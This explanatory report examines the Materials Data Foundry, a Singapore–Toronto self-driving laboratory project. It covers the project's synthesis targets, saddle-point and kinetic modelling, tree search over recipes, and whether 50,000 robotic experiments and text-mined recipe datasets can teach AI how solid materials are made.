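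The best-known result from Aspuru-Guzik's side is a search for organic laser materials, carbon-based molecules that amplify light. Wiseman (2024), writing for the Acceleration Consortium, reports that six teams in five laboratories on three continents found at least 21 top-performing candidates in two months, compared with ten to 20 in the previous few decades. The laboratories coordinated through a cloud-based system, which *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) describes as letting each site design, make and test molecules without waiting for the others. A project split between Singapore and Toronto could use the same arrangement. The chemistry is less transferable, because the teams made molecules rather than crystalline solids that need many furnace steps.

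Novoselov's institute, NUS I-FIM, has automated work on membranes. Its *Robotic automation takes root in the laboratory* reports that Daria Andreeva's team programmed collaborative robots to make graphene-oxide membranes in various configurations, and used machine learning to predict their properties. The institute's undated page *Material Robotics Lab (MRL)* describes two automated rigs that can run long series of pre-set tests of how substances pass through membranes, with machine learning as a possible later addition. To run as a closed loop, the rigs would need software that chose tests based on earlier results. Another tool, which combines a nanoparticle maker with Raman and photoluminescence measurements, was still being designed.

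Most of the partners' work so far has involved liquids, molecules or soft films. Powders are harder for robots to handle because they clump and stick, and furnaces are slow to heat and cool. The Toronto inorganic laboratory is one exception among the partners. Elsewhere, according to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, researchers have run closed loops that grow carbon nanotubes and epitaxial films, which are crystalline layers whose atoms align with those of the surface below. The Singapore plan therefore doesn't depend on automating vapour growth for the first time.

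### Coatings for magnesium

The third opening target is the coating for magnesium alloys. Magnesium is less than a quarter as dense as steel, which makes it attractive for vehicles, but it corrodes easily. The universities want to protect it with high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals, often five or more, in similar proportions. The name comes from the same mixing entropy that spoils many predicted crystals. Randomly mixing five metals in equal amounts lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 5 per atom, or about 0.18 eV at 1,000 °C, compared with 0.076 eV for two metals. That can help keep the metals together in a single disordered crystal.

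The stated goal is a coating on magnesium that outlasts commercial zinc–nickel on steel, which is a demanding benchmark. A zinc–nickel coating in which 11 to 15% of the atoms are nickel can corrode up to five times more slowly than pure zinc in a salt-spray test, according to *Development of an automated millifluidic platform and data-analysis pipeline* (2022). Zinc–nickel also protects the steel at a scratch, because zinc gives up electrons more readily than iron does and so corrodes first. The new coatings will probably lack this advantage, because magnesium gives up electrons more readily than iron, nickel, cobalt or chromium. If a coating made of those metals had a scratch or pinhole, the magnesium there would corrode instead, possibly faster than with no coating at all, so the coating would have to be almost free of holes.

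The partners are best equipped for this target. Jason Hattrick-Simpers, the Toronto professor who speaks for the project's practical side in the launch release, worked on a scanning droplet cell. *Towards automated design of corrosion resistant alloy coatings* (2022) explains that the cell brings a flowing liquid into contact with a circle about 4.5 mm wide on the sample. It uses one solution to electroplate an alloy onto that spot and another to test how the spot corrodes. Software can then change the solution or the current and plate another film. This is already a closed loop that varies the process settings as well as the composition.

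*A High Throughput Aqueous Passivation Testing Methodology for Compositionally Complex Alloys* (2023) applies the same kind of cell to films of aluminium, cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel. Iron and nickel each made up 15% of the atoms, and the other three metals varied across the sample. Two tests looked for a good passive film, the thin oxide layer that also protects stainless steel. One applied a small alternating voltage to measure how strongly the film resists current. The other changed the voltage steadily to measure how the film responds as conditions become more corrosive. Stainless steels and a known high-entropy alloy served as controls.

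These quick tests are good for ranking candidates, but they don't show how long a coating will last on a car. The launch release doesn't specify a test, a coating thickness or a number of hours, so nobody outside the project could tell whether a new coating had met the target.

### What Nvidia and VeChain are to contribute

NUS says the industrial partners will help build datasets of reaction landscapes, which map the energy of atoms as they rearrange. Building these datasets takes many simulations, and Nvidia is well suited to the work because it makes both the chips and the software for them. AI4X's *Conference Program* (2026) includes two talks with titles about ALCHEMI, Nvidia's toolkit for simulating materials, and one panel entry lists Aspuru-Guzik under both the Acceleration Consortium and Nvidia. The universities also expect their industrial links to bring access to talent and joint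 PhD programmes.

VeChain's part is less clear, because the universities do not explain what the blockchain is for and none of the project's five promised deliverables mentions one. Even a tamper-proof record of contributions could not show that the furnace was at the right temperature or that the sample was pure. Such errors are more likely than tampering in a dataset of recipes, and researchers usually catch them by calibrating the instruments and repeating some of the experiments.

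### Where the project stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the laboratory had opened, and no dataset, trained model, protocol or recipe had appeared under the Materials Data Foundry's name. This is unsurprising, because the project had launched less than six months earlier and may last up to five years.

The agreement with ATLANT 3D is still the most specific information about new equipment. The company's machines build on atomic layer deposition, which exposes a surface to two gases in turn and adds at most about one layer of atoms per cycle. ATLANT 3D's version works on small areas, so one wafer could hold many samples made under different conditions. This would help a laboratory compare ways of making a material. ATLANT 3D (2026) announced the agreement on 16 April, two weeks before the university did. The intended uses include two-dimensional materials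 and catalysts, but not protective coatings for metals.

Toronto's experience suggests that the building phase could take a while. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, lists 50 self-driving laboratories at the university and 42 new self-driving workflows that year. Yet Aspuru-Guzik describes the consortium as "still in the build phase" after three years of a seven-year grant. According to the report, nobody can buy a self-driving laboratory off the shelf, and they are often expensive to build and difficult to reproduce. The Singapore team has a much smaller grant, but it can borrow Toronto's designs and software.

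AI may also shorten the work of setting up the machines. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that develop the controls and robot skills a laboratory needs for a new experiment and test them in simulation before physical trials. Aspuru-Guzik is a co-author, and Nvidia is among the affiliations. In the demonstration, the system made tiny particles of cadmium sulfide, a semiconductor, in 96 small wells. The process had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. The team has yet to test whether reusing these skills reduces the engineering work in later experiments, and working with a furnace at 800 °C would be harder than heating a plate of liquids to 60 °C.

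## How can an algorithm search for a recipe?

The team behind the Materials Data Foundry plans to use a chain of calculations to choose the steps of a recipe as well as their settings. The National University of Singapore lists the methods in its launch release. Machine-learned interatomic potentials and saddle-point searches would estimate how fast individual atomic steps happen. Markov models and stochastic differential equations would turn those rates into predictions for a whole sample, and Monte Carlo tree search would use the predictions to compare routes and choose which to try.

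### Valleys, passes and rates

Chemists picture the possible arrangements of a set of atoms as a landscape, in which each point is an arrangement and the height is its energy. This landscape has far more than two horizontal directions. For example, describing a crystal whose repeating unit contains 24 atoms takes more than 70 numbers, and each number adds a direction.

Valleys in this landscape are stable or metastable arrangements of atoms. To move between valleys, the atoms have to cross a ridge. The easiest crossing is a saddle point, which Yuanqi Du of Cornell University describes in Chemistry World's *AI predicts transition states with exceptional precision* as the lowest point along a mountain ridge that connects two valleys. The height of the saddle point above the starting valley is the energy barrier.

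At a saddle point, the ground is level, but it slopes down forwards and backwards along the path and up in every other direction. Researchers check this with the Hessian, a table of the landscape's curvatures, which must have exactly one negative eigenvalue. *Molecular Pawns on a Surface Chessboard* (2026), which covers simulations of small pieces of graphene on metal surfaces, describes a reaction network as the valleys and the saddle points that link them.

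The barrier *E* largely determines how fast a step happens:

rate = ν exp(−*E* / *kT*)

The attempt frequency ν, typically about 10¹³ per second, is roughly how often the atoms vibrate towards the pass. The exponential is the fraction of attempts with enough energy to get over the pass. As before, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature.

Suppose an intermediate can turn into the wanted crystal over a barrier of 1.5 eV, or into a by-product over a barrier of 1.6 eV. At 900 K (627 °C), *kT* is 0.0776 eV. The rate is then about 40,000 per second for the crystal and 11,000 per second for the by-product, a ratio of 3.6, so 78% of the intermediate becomes the wanted crystal.

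Small errors in the barriers can reverse this prediction. If a model puts the first barrier 0.1 eV too high, it predicts equal amounts of the two products. If it also puts the second 0.1 eV too low, it predicts that the by-product will dominate by 3.6 to 1. If the errors on the two barriers were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 eV, the model would rank the products wrongly about 24% of the time.

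The ratio is less sensitive to barrier differences at higher temperatures. At 300 K, the same 0.1 eV difference changes the ratio by a factor of 48. The attempt frequency ν also matters. At 900 K, a tenfold difference in ν between two steps has the same effect as a 0.18 eV difference in their barriers.

### Why fast models struggle at the pass

Density functional theory can calculate these energies, but slowly. Each calculation takes from minutes to an hour for cells of up to 24 atoms, according to Gallant, Mrdjenovich and Persson (2026), in *An Investigation into the Kinetic Persistence of TiO2 Polymorphs*. A single search for a path between two crystals took them on the order of 100,000 energy evaluations. Run one after another at ten minutes each, these would take almost two years.

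A machine-learned interatomic potential avoids most of this work. For each atom, the model takes a description of the nearby atoms and returns that atom's share of the energy. The shares add up to the total energy, and the slope of that total with respect to the atoms' positions gives the forces. Developers adjust the model until its energies and forces match a large set of quantum calculations.

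Most of those calculations describe atoms at or near the bottom of a valley. In the example above, only about four attempts in a billion have enough energy to cross the lower barrier, so an ordinary simulation hardly ever visits the pass. The potential has to extrapolate there, and its estimates tend to be too low. SciLM's *MaterialsSaddles*, a public dataset of saddle points found with such a potential, comes with a warning that these models systematically underestimate barriers. If a potential underestimated every barrier by the same amount, its ranking of the products would still be correct and only the speeds would be wrong, but the errors may not be equal.

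More quantum calculations near the passes would help, but researchers first have to find the passes, which is why they wanted the potential. *Transferable Learning of Reaction Pathways from Geometric Priors* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and suggests active learning as a possible solution. Researchers would use a rough potential to find rough paths, correct the energies along them with density functional theory, then retrain the potential and search again.

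Gallant and colleagues did one round of this for titanium dioxide. They took ten arrangements from the middle of each path that a general-purpose potential had found, recalculated them with density functional theory and retrained the model on the results, using a slower, more accurate potential as an intermediate teacher. On arrangements held back for testing, the error fell from 0.184 to 0.019 eV per atom, which still adds up to 0.23 eV for a cell of 12 atoms. Some of this will cancel when the valley and the pass have similar errors, but the rest could still be too large to tell which of two barriers 0.1 eV apart is lower.

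Tests on catalysts gave similar results. *A Generalized Machine-learned Interatomic Potential for Chemical Reaction Pathways and Transition States*, a conference abstract, reports energy barriers within 0.1 to 0.3 eV of density functional theory values in three case studies. One was the Tafel step, in which two hydrogen atoms on a catalyst join to form hydrogen gas. An error of that size changes the predicted reaction rate by a factor of 3.6 to 48 at 900 K, and by up to about 100,000 at room temperature. The potential is therefore accurate enough to rule out clearly poor pathways but not to choose between two good ones.

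Much more training data near the passes may reduce the error. *AIMNet2-rxn* (2025) reports that existing potentials were not accurate enough for a wide range of reactions, and introduces one trained on about 4.7 million quantum calculations. The new potential covers organic molecules, which contain far fewer elements than the oxides and alloys the Foundry is meant to study.

The Singapore plan also includes uncertainty estimates. A common method is to train several potentials on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. If five potentials estimate the gap between the two barriers at 0.15, 0.12, 0.09, 0.02 and −0.03 eV, the average is 0.07 eV and the spread is about as large. The ranking of the barriers is then unreliable, and the software should run a quantum calculation instead. Goswami's *transition state* describes maps of reaction paths with contours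 that show where the predictions are reliable. Agreement between potentials is limited evidence that they are right, because potentials trained on the same data can all underestimate the same barrier.

The robots could supply a measurement, which more computing cannot. If the by-product makes up 20 to 25% of the output in an experiment at 900 K, the main product forms three to four times as fast as the by-product. The formula then gives a gap between the barriers of 0.09 to 0.11 eV, a narrower range than any of the potentials above could give. This assumes that the attempt frequencies are equal and that no other reactions consume either product. The laboratory would have to check both assumptions by repeating the run at several temperatures.

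### Searching for saddle points

When researchers know both the starting material and the product, they usually find the pass between them with the nudged elastic band method. The software lays a chain of intermediate arrangements between the two valleys and moves the chain sideways and downhill, while imaginary springs keep the arrangements evenly spaced. In one version, the highest arrangement then climbs to the saddle point. Goswami reports a refinement that needed 46% fewer force calculations on a standard test set and 28% fewer for the movements of seven-atom islands on platinum.

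Nobody knows all the intermediates and by-products of a new recipe in advance, so the search needs to start from one side only. The university mentions "advanced saddle-point search methods" without naming any, but the AI4X conference programme strongly suggests that one is high-index saddle dynamics. Two hours after the launch, Stephen Dale gave a talk on "High-index saddle dynamics for the automated mapping of reaction routes". Vitalii Sagan presented a poster on a reaction network for making hexagonal boron nitride, an atom-thin insulator. A molecular version of the same method had generated the network automatically.

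Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SaddleScape V1.0*, explain how the method works. The index of a level point is the number of independent directions in which the ground falls away. A valley has index 0, an ordinary pass has index 1, and a point of index 2 is more like a hilltop where several passes meet. To find a point of index *k*, the software estimates the *k* directions with the lowest curvature, written **v**₁ to **v***ₖ*, and moves the atoms according to

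d**x**/d*t* = **F** − 2[(**v**₁·**F**)**v**₁ + … + (**v***ₖ*·**F**)**v***ₖ*]

where **x** is the arrangement and **F** the force, which always points downhill. Subtracting twice the force along a direction reverses it. The atoms therefore climb in the chosen directions and descend in all the others. After each small move, the software updates its estimate of the directions.

For example, the energy landscape (*x*² − 1)² + (*y*² − 1)² has four valleys, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). At the point (0.5, 0.9), the force is (1.5, 0.68), and following it leads down to the valley at (1, 1). The curvature is lowest along *x*, so a search for a pass reverses only the *x* part of the force, giving (−1.5, 0.68). Following this modified force leads to (0, 1), the pass between the valleys at (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

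This landscape also has a point of index 2, at (0, 0). Small pushes away from it, followed by searches for points of index 1, lead to all four passes, and pushes from the passes lead to all four valleys. The search produces the whole map from one starting point, without guessing a product in advance. Liu and colleagues' software automates this downward search. Previously, researchers had to set up each connection by hand.

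Real landscapes are much more complicated. *A model-free shrinking-dimer saddle dynamics for finding saddle point and solution landscape* (2022) points out that saddle points of high index greatly outnumber valleys and ordinary passes, so mapping them all is infeasible for a large group of atoms. It also runs the search on a Gaussian process, the kind of surrogate model used in Bayesian optimisation, to reduce the number of computationally demanding force calculations. Researchers have applied high-index searches to systems including liquid crystals, quasicrystals and crystal energy surfaces, but most of these studies examine how structures change, not how to make them in a furnace.

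MaterialsSaddles already contains 34,135,597 ordinary passes, or saddle points. About 31.3 million are in bulk crystals, 2.8 million on catalyst surfaces and 35,000 in battery materials. Most come from the dimer method, which also starts from one side and reverses the force along a single direction. SciLM pushed the atoms off each saddle point in both directions and kept the result only if the atoms settled into two different valleys. But SciLM has not reported how many searches failed, and the energies come from a potential that probably underestimates the barriers.

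### A trial on titanium dioxide

Finding many transition states between crystal structures doesn't necessarily reveal the path with the lowest barrier. Gallant and colleagues tested the search for that path on eight crystal forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment and well-studied photocatalyst. They wanted to know whether a metastable form survives because high barriers separate it from more stable ones.

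Their algorithm divides the landscape into small steps, each a slight strain of the crystal or a slight shift of one atom. It first uses A*, a standard route-finding method, to find a short path between two forms that stays below an energy ceiling. It then lowers the ceiling to just below the highest point on that path and searches again. When it can find no more paths, the last successful ceiling is an upper limit on the barrier. The values below are in eV per atom.

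| Transformation | Barrier found by Gallant and colleagues | Earlier calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Baddeleyite form to columbite form | 0.008 | no barrier |
| TiO₂-B to anatase | 0.039 | 0.093 |
| Columbite form to rutile | 0.096 | 0.077 |
| Anatase to rutile | 0.227 | 0.233 to 0.333 |
| Brookite to anatase | 1.316 | 0.073 and 0.320 |

Four of the five barriers are reasonably close to earlier results, but the new barrier for brookite and anatase is at least four times as high. The group attributes this to the search rather than the potential. The brookite cell has 24 atoms, a path can be more than 1,000 steps long, and each point has more than 120 neighbours, so the software probably reached its 24-hour limit before it found the path with the lower barrier. If the potential were the cause, the smaller cells should have shown similar discrepancies.

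This matters for the Foundry because better potentials would not have fixed that kind of error. Missing the path caused an error of about 1 eV per atom, roughly fifty times the retrained potential's typical error.

The match with experiments was also mixed. The search found low barriers for the two high-pressure forms, which fits their tendency to decay at ordinary pressure. But chemists can make and keep TiO₂-B despite its low barrier, and nobody has reported one hypothetical form even though the search found only very high barriers for it. The barriers also can't go straight into the rate formula, because they describe a crystal that changes everywhere at once, while most real crystals change from a small nucleus that spreads. Gallant and colleagues give a different reason for treating the barriers as qualitative, which is that the underlying quantum method puts the three common forms in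 the wrong order of energy.

### From single steps to a whole sample

Once the software has the barriers, it can build a Markov model, which lists the states and the rate of each move between them. The next move depends only on the present state, not on how the sample got there. The chance of each move is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates out of that state. For the intermediate with barriers of 1.5 and 1.6 eV, the chances at 900 K are 78% and 22%, and the average wait before a move is about 20 millionths of a second.

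Prediction errors compound along a route. If a recipe has three such forks and the wanted branch has a 78% chance at each, 48% of the material becomes the intended product. A model that was wrong by 0.1 eV at every fork, and so gave each branch a 50% chance, would predict a yield of only 12.5%, and the search might discard a good recipe.

*Exploring Gas-Phase Chemical Reactions in NH3/B2H6 Systems for Chemical Vapor Deposition* (Jeong, van Duin and Xuan, 2024) gives an example of this kind of simplification for a real material. The researchers simulated ammonia reacting with diborane, a gas of boron and hydrogen, a reaction that can lead to hexagonal boron nitride. They found hundreds of reaction pathways and reduced them to a small kinetic model that covers only the reactions in the gas. According to *Molecular Pawns on a Surface Chessboard*, a metal surface can lower the barriers drastically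 and change the mechanism altogether, so a model of how the sheet grows would need a separate set of saddle points for the surface.

The Markov assumption also fits solids less well than gases. How quickly two powders react depends on grain size and on any layer of product already formed between them. A modeller can include these facts in the definition of a state, but the number of states then grows quickly. Tracking every atom through an hour in a furnace would be infeasible.

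For the large-scale behaviour, the team therefore plans to use stochastic differential equations. These track a few measurable quantities, such as the width of a growing crystal, instead of the atoms:

d*X* = *a*(*X*) d*t* + *b*(*X*) d*W*

In a short time d*t*, the quantity *X* changes by a predictable amount, which depends on *a*, plus a random amount, which depends on *b* and the random noise d*W*. Suppose an island of molybdenum disulfide widens by 0.5 micrometres a minute on average, and *b* is 0.3 micrometres per square root of a minute (both numbers are invented). After 16 minutes its expected width is 0.5 × 16 = 8 micrometres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √16 = 1.2 micrometres.

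In practice, *a* and *b* would depend on the temperature and gas supply, and a neural network could learn them from simulations or from measurements taken during growth. The random part is also useful, because two recipes can give the same average width while one gives much more scatter, and a manufacturer would want the one with less scatter.

Several talks at the June conference were about this kind of model. Qianxiao Li gave one called "Learning mesoscopic dynamics", where "mesoscopic" means between the scale of atoms and the scale of whole samples. Mengyi Chen spoke on learning macroscopic stochastic dynamics in a scalable way. The university reports no test of such an equation on a growing semiconductor or catalyst, and it doesn't explain how the rates in the Markov model would determine *a* and *b*. Determining them is hard because the width of an island depends on an enormous number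 of atomic steps.

### Choosing between routes

The last part of the chain is Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Its tree starts from a single point and branches at every decision. In a recipe, the first decision might be between powders and gases, and later ones might set the temperature or the growth rate.

*Automatic Retrosynthetic Pathway Planning Using Template-free Models* (2019) describes the four steps that the search repeats. It selects a promising branch, expands it by adding a further decision, simulates the rest of the route to get a reward, and passes that reward back up the tree to update the scores. A common formula for the selection step is

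score = *Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the average reward from a branch so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of trials of all the branches at that fork. The square root is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets the size of the bonus. Like expected improvement, the rule balances known quality against the chance that a branch will turn out better than expected.

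Here is a small invented tree for molybdenum disulfide, with a limit of S$100 per sample:

| Route | Next decision | Cost per sample | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder | 700 °C | S$50 | Yes |
| Powder | 800 °C | S$55 | Yes |
| Gas | Slow growth | S$120 | No |
| Gas | Fast growth | S$80 | Yes |

The reward is the predicted quality of the sheet on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the search has tried the powder route eight times, with an average reward of 0.60, and the gas route twice, with an average of 0.50. With *c* = 0.5, the scores are:

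| Route | Trials *n* | Average reward *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder | 8 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Gas | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

The search selects gas, even though powder has done better so far. It rejects slow growth, which would break the cost limit, and simulates fast growth. If the reward is 0.20, the average for gas falls to 0.40 and its score to 0.85. The score for powder is still 0.87, so the search returns to powder for the next trial.

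The cost limit prevents the search from testing slow growth, which might have given an excellent sheet. A less strict method would subtract part of the cost from the reward, so that an expensive route could still win if it were good enough. The university wants its search to respect limits on energy use, cost or environmental impact, but hasn't announced which of the two methods it will use.

Chemists have used this kind of search on organic molecules for nearly a decade. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017) combined it with three neural networks to work backwards from a target molecule to available building blocks, which rarely took more than 15 to 20 steps. Organic chemists have many reactions that work in roughly the same way on different molecules, so a network can learn which ones to suggest. Solid-state chemists have few such reactions, because changing one ingredient can change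 every intermediate.

*Retro* (2020) notes that, even for molecules, the simulations take time and random ones can give very inaccurate estimates of a route's value. For the Foundry, each simulation would use the Markov model and the growth equation, so any errors in the barriers would affect its estimate. A search through many routes also tends to pick those whose estimates are too high. If ten routes are equally good and each estimate has a typical error of 0.1, the best-looking one will on average appear about 0.15 better than it is. The robots would therefore need to test several of the leading routes, and the software would have to learn from those that perform worse than predicted.

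For solids, a more direct approach is to search for recipes without calculating saddle points. *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) introduces ARROWS³, an algorithm that chooses the starting powders for a target and improves its choices as results come in. The paper noted that such algorithms were not yet widely used in inorganic synthesis at the time. A method like this is the natural alternative to the Foundry's plan. If it found recipes in as few experiments, the computationally demanding calculations of barriers would do little to help choose a route, though they might still explain why the route worked.

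### How new is the plan?

The university calls its approach to reaction landscapes "genuinely novel", citing in particular its use of machine-learned potentials near saddle points, together with advanced searches and uncertainty estimates. It says this will make possible "the first large-scale database of reaction landscapes".

None of the components is new on its own. McDermott, Dwaraknath and Persson published a reaction network for solid-state synthesis in 2021, which *Finding Pathways in Reaction Networks guided by Energy Barriers* (2025) cites. That network uses thermochemical data, while the 2025 paper takes energy barriers into account when choosing a pathway. *ReactionAtlas* (2026), which appeared in the month of the launch, uses machine learning to explore reaction networks from scratch. Researchers had run saddle dynamics on a learned model by 2022. Physicists have combined saddle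 searches with Markov models since the early 2000s to simulate atoms moving on surfaces over long periods.

The university's claim to be first with such a database is hard to defend in its broadest form. MaterialsSaddles already offers 34 million saddle points in solids and on surfaces, and the Foundry has yet to publish any. SciLM gives no release date for MaterialsSaddles, so it may not have existed when the university made its claim in June. The university could still be first in a narrower sense, because each entry in MaterialsSaddles is a single step between two neighbouring valleys, such as an atom hopping into a vacancy. A database of reaction landscapes for synthesis would have to join such steps into routes from real ingredients to a finished solid, and preferably show which of them occur in an experiment.

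The strongest argument that this approach is new is its combination of methods. None of the works above connects barriers in a growing solid to a Markov model, a learned equation for the whole sample and a tree search with a cost limit, and then has robots test the chosen route. For the Foundry's target materials, no one appears to have demonstrated even some of the smaller links, such as the one from atomic rates to a growth equation for a real furnace.

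Hexagonal boron nitride would be a sensible first test of the whole chain. Its ingredients can be simple gases, Jeong and colleagues have already simplified the gas reactions, and Sagan's poster suggests that a network built from saddle searches exists. Mass spectrometry could check whether the predicted intermediates appear before anyone used the method on an oxide of four or five metals.

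## Would 50,000 experiments be enough to teach AI how materials are made?

Calculated barriers can only suggest a recipe, so the models will also need records of what happened in real furnaces. The Materials Data Foundry is meant to supply 50,000 of these records. If the team chooses the experiments well, that is probably enough to teach a model how a few families of materials are made, but far too few to cover solids in general.

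The National University of Singapore promises to publish open records of each experiment, from the steps to the outcome, along with the schemas (the rules for what a record contains). The university calls the experiments "high-fidelity" but hasn't said what counts as one experiment. It could be a whole furnace run or one of a hundred spots on a single wafer. The university also hasn't said how many materials the experiments will cover, or how often the robots will repeat a run to see how much the results vary.

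### The largest dataset of what?

The university's broadest claim is "the world's largest open materials dataset", and a narrower version is the largest real-world dataset of synthesis routes and properties for solids. The broad claim is wrong if taken literally. In 2024 Barroso-Luque and colleagues at Meta released Open Materials 2024, which contains more than 110 million quantum calculations, over 2,000 times the Foundry's target.

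Whether the narrower claim is true depends on what one counts. Researchers have built large collections by using software to extract recipes from published papers (text mining) and by making many small samples at once.

| Collection | One entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Materials Data Foundry (planned) | One experiment, not yet defined | 50,000 |
| Solid-state recipes from papers, 2025 | One reaction reported in a paper | 80,806 |
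| Solution recipes from papers, 2021 | One recipe reported in a paper | 35,675 |
| NREL thin films, 2018 | One point on a coated plate | about 140,000 |
| Caltech metal oxides, 2019 | One printed and heated spot | 179,072 |
| Open Catalyst Experiments, 2024 | One sample of a possible catalyst | 572 |
| Open Materials 2024 | One quantum calculation | over 110 million |

Researchers at NREL, an American renewable-energy laboratory, grow films from vapour so that the composition varies across each plate. When Zakutayev and colleagues described the database in 2018, its 140,000 entries came from just over 4,000 plates, or about 35 points per plate. More than half of the data was public, and about 80,000 entries included synthesis conditions. But points on the same plate are made under mostly the same conditions, so researchers learn less about the process from 35 of them than from 35 separate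 runs.

At Caltech, Stein and colleagues inkjet-printed metal oxides, heated them, and published images and light-absorption spectra of the spots. Caltech's wider archive holds millions of experiments, according to Soedarmadji and colleagues, but that total includes measurements as well as syntheses, so one sample can account for several experiments.

Open Catalyst Experiments, in which the University of Toronto took part, is tiny by comparison. But the team turned samples into 441 electrodes and ran them in electrolysis cells, which is much closer to how a catalyst is used than photographing a printed spot.

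The text-mined entries also differ because they describe samples made for other purposes. *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model* (Lee, Cruse and colleagues, 2025) lists the ingredients, the target, any impurities and the reported mixing and heating conditions. The older *Dataset of Solution-based Inorganic Materials Synthesis Recipes Extracted from the Scientific Literature* (2021) also gives quantities, which matter more when materials are made in solution.

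None of these collections routinely follows a sample through its intermediates to a test of its performance. The Foundry could therefore have the largest open dataset of that particular kind, which would be a real achievement and a much smaller claim than the one in the release. (It also has a near-namesake. The American Materials Data Facility has the same initials and a sister platform called Foundry-ML, but it publishes other researchers' datasets and makes no materials itself.)

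### What S$200 buys

A S$10 million grant spread over 50,000 experiments provides S$200 for each, or about S$175 after the host institution's overheads. That has to pay for the chemicals and a share of the robots, salaries, software and AI models. The universities' seed funding and any help from the industrial partners would add an unknown amount.

The timetable is also tight. If the grant runs for five years and building the laboratory takes two, the robots have to complete about 46 experiments a day for the remaining three. A furnace with a six-hour programme can do at most four runs a day, so processing one sample per run would keep about a dozen furnaces busy around the clock. With 50 samples per run, the project would need only 1,000 runs, or about one a day.

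The team will therefore probably have to make many samples at once, and its dataset may look more like NREL's than one might expect from the phrase "50,000 experiments". Composition is easy to vary across a plate, but temperature history, one of the things the Foundry most wants to vary, is harder because everything in one furnace heats up together.

Chemists typically need 10 to 30 trials to perfect one publishable recipe, according to *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024). At that rate, 50,000 experiments would produce about 1,700 to 5,000 finished recipes. The first large text-mined dataset already covered 13,009 different target materials, but it included almost none of the failed trials behind them.

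### Why published recipes have taught models so little

Text mining looked like a cheap way to get the data. In *Text-mined dataset of inorganic materials synthesis recipes* (2019), Kononova, Huo and colleagues reasoned that, without a fundamental theory of synthesis, a model might learn from past recipes instead. Wenhao Sun, now at the University of Michigan, worked on that dataset and the one for solution-based synthesis, and later became their most thorough critic.

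The first problem is that many recipes are for similar materials. By 2020 the solid-state dataset had grown to 31,782 recipes, but Sun and David found only 4,855 distinct combinations of elements among the targets. The solution recipes were even less varied, with two combinations accounting for a fifth of them. Oxides made up 91.5% of the solid-state set. Chemists know of 532 combinations of elements that form ternary sulfides, which contain two metals and sulfur, but the dataset had recipes for 72. Many of the others date from before 2000, and the text mining covered only papers published from that year on.

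Chemists also copy each other. The dataset's 237 recipes for the superconductor YBCO and related compounds have an average reaction time of 54 hours, and 80% of them use barium carbonate. Barium peroxide can produce YBCO in 25 minutes. Few people use it, perhaps because it reacts slowly with air, which makes it harder to weigh accurately. A model trained on these recipes would therefore hardly ever suggest it.

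The pattern is similar for bismuth ferrite, a material with both magnetic and electric order. *Text Mining the Literature to Inform Experiments and Rationalize Impurity Phase Formation* covers 331 syntheses from solution, 317 of which start from the same type of metal salt. About 24% gave an impure product, compared with 114 out of 221 (about 52%) of the powder syntheses that Lee and colleagues collected. The solution route may be cleaner, but the difference could also lie in the reporting, because chemists decide which samples to write up and how carefully to look for impurities. A laboratory could find out by running both routes and measuring every product in the same way.

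Many published recipes are vague as well. When the text-mining team checked 100 synthesis paragraphs by hand, 30 did not name all the ingredients and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction. Other details go unreported because nobody knows they matter. In *The promise and pitfalls of AI for molecular and materials synthesis*, David, Sun and Coley (2023) call these "unknown unknowns". Chemists have told Sun, for instance, that compounds called oxynitrides can be easier to make in winter than in summer, and that the pattern of grinding in a mortar can change how a battery material performs.

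Models trained on the recipes predict what chemists would do. One model predicted temperatures within 100 °C of the published value half the time. Another included the published ingredients among its first five suggestions for 82% of target materials. But a published temperature is one that worked, not necessarily the best one, and chemists often choose a time of 24 hours because it is convenient to come back the next day. Sun and David conclude that the models have mostly learned how chemists think.

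They also cite an experiment directly relevant to the Foundry, in which Jia and colleagues (2019) studied a family of metal oxides that form in hot water around organic molecules. Models trained on reactions with randomly chosen conditions did better than models trained on a larger set whose conditions chemists had chosen. This is good evidence that a modest number of well-spread experiments can be more useful than a large archive, though it comes from one family of compounds.

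### Is the critique too harsh?

Sun presented the paper at a conference, and *Discovering synthesis targets* (Anker, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) records the discussion. Aspuru-Guzik, now one of the Foundry's leaders, took part. In most of the questions about Sun's paper, participants accepted its diagnosis and asked what to do about it.

Andres Marulanda Bran came closest to a challenge, suggesting that a language model could convert the text of a recipe directly into numbers that represent the material. Some researchers had found this useful for optimising reactions. Sun was "fairly unoptimistic" about it. Suppose a reaction finishes in 21 minutes, but three chemists leave it for 6, 12 and 24 hours, and all report success. No model could recover the 21 minutes from their papers. The Foundry could find the actual reaction time by measuring during synthesis, if its instruments work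 in the furnace.

Later work makes text mining look more useful than the critique suggests. The dataset of Lee and colleagues includes 18,869 syntheses that gave impurities. A large language model found them by reading the results sections of papers as well as the recipes. For the heat-resistant carbide Ti₃AlC₂, 57% of the syntheses from the pure elements gave a clean product, compared with 94% (32 of 34) of those from two ready-made carbides. Chemists can draw a practical lesson from this without a sophisticated model. But the extraction is imperfect. In a test on 83 reactions, the software missed about three in ten targets, and the test contained only 21 impurities.

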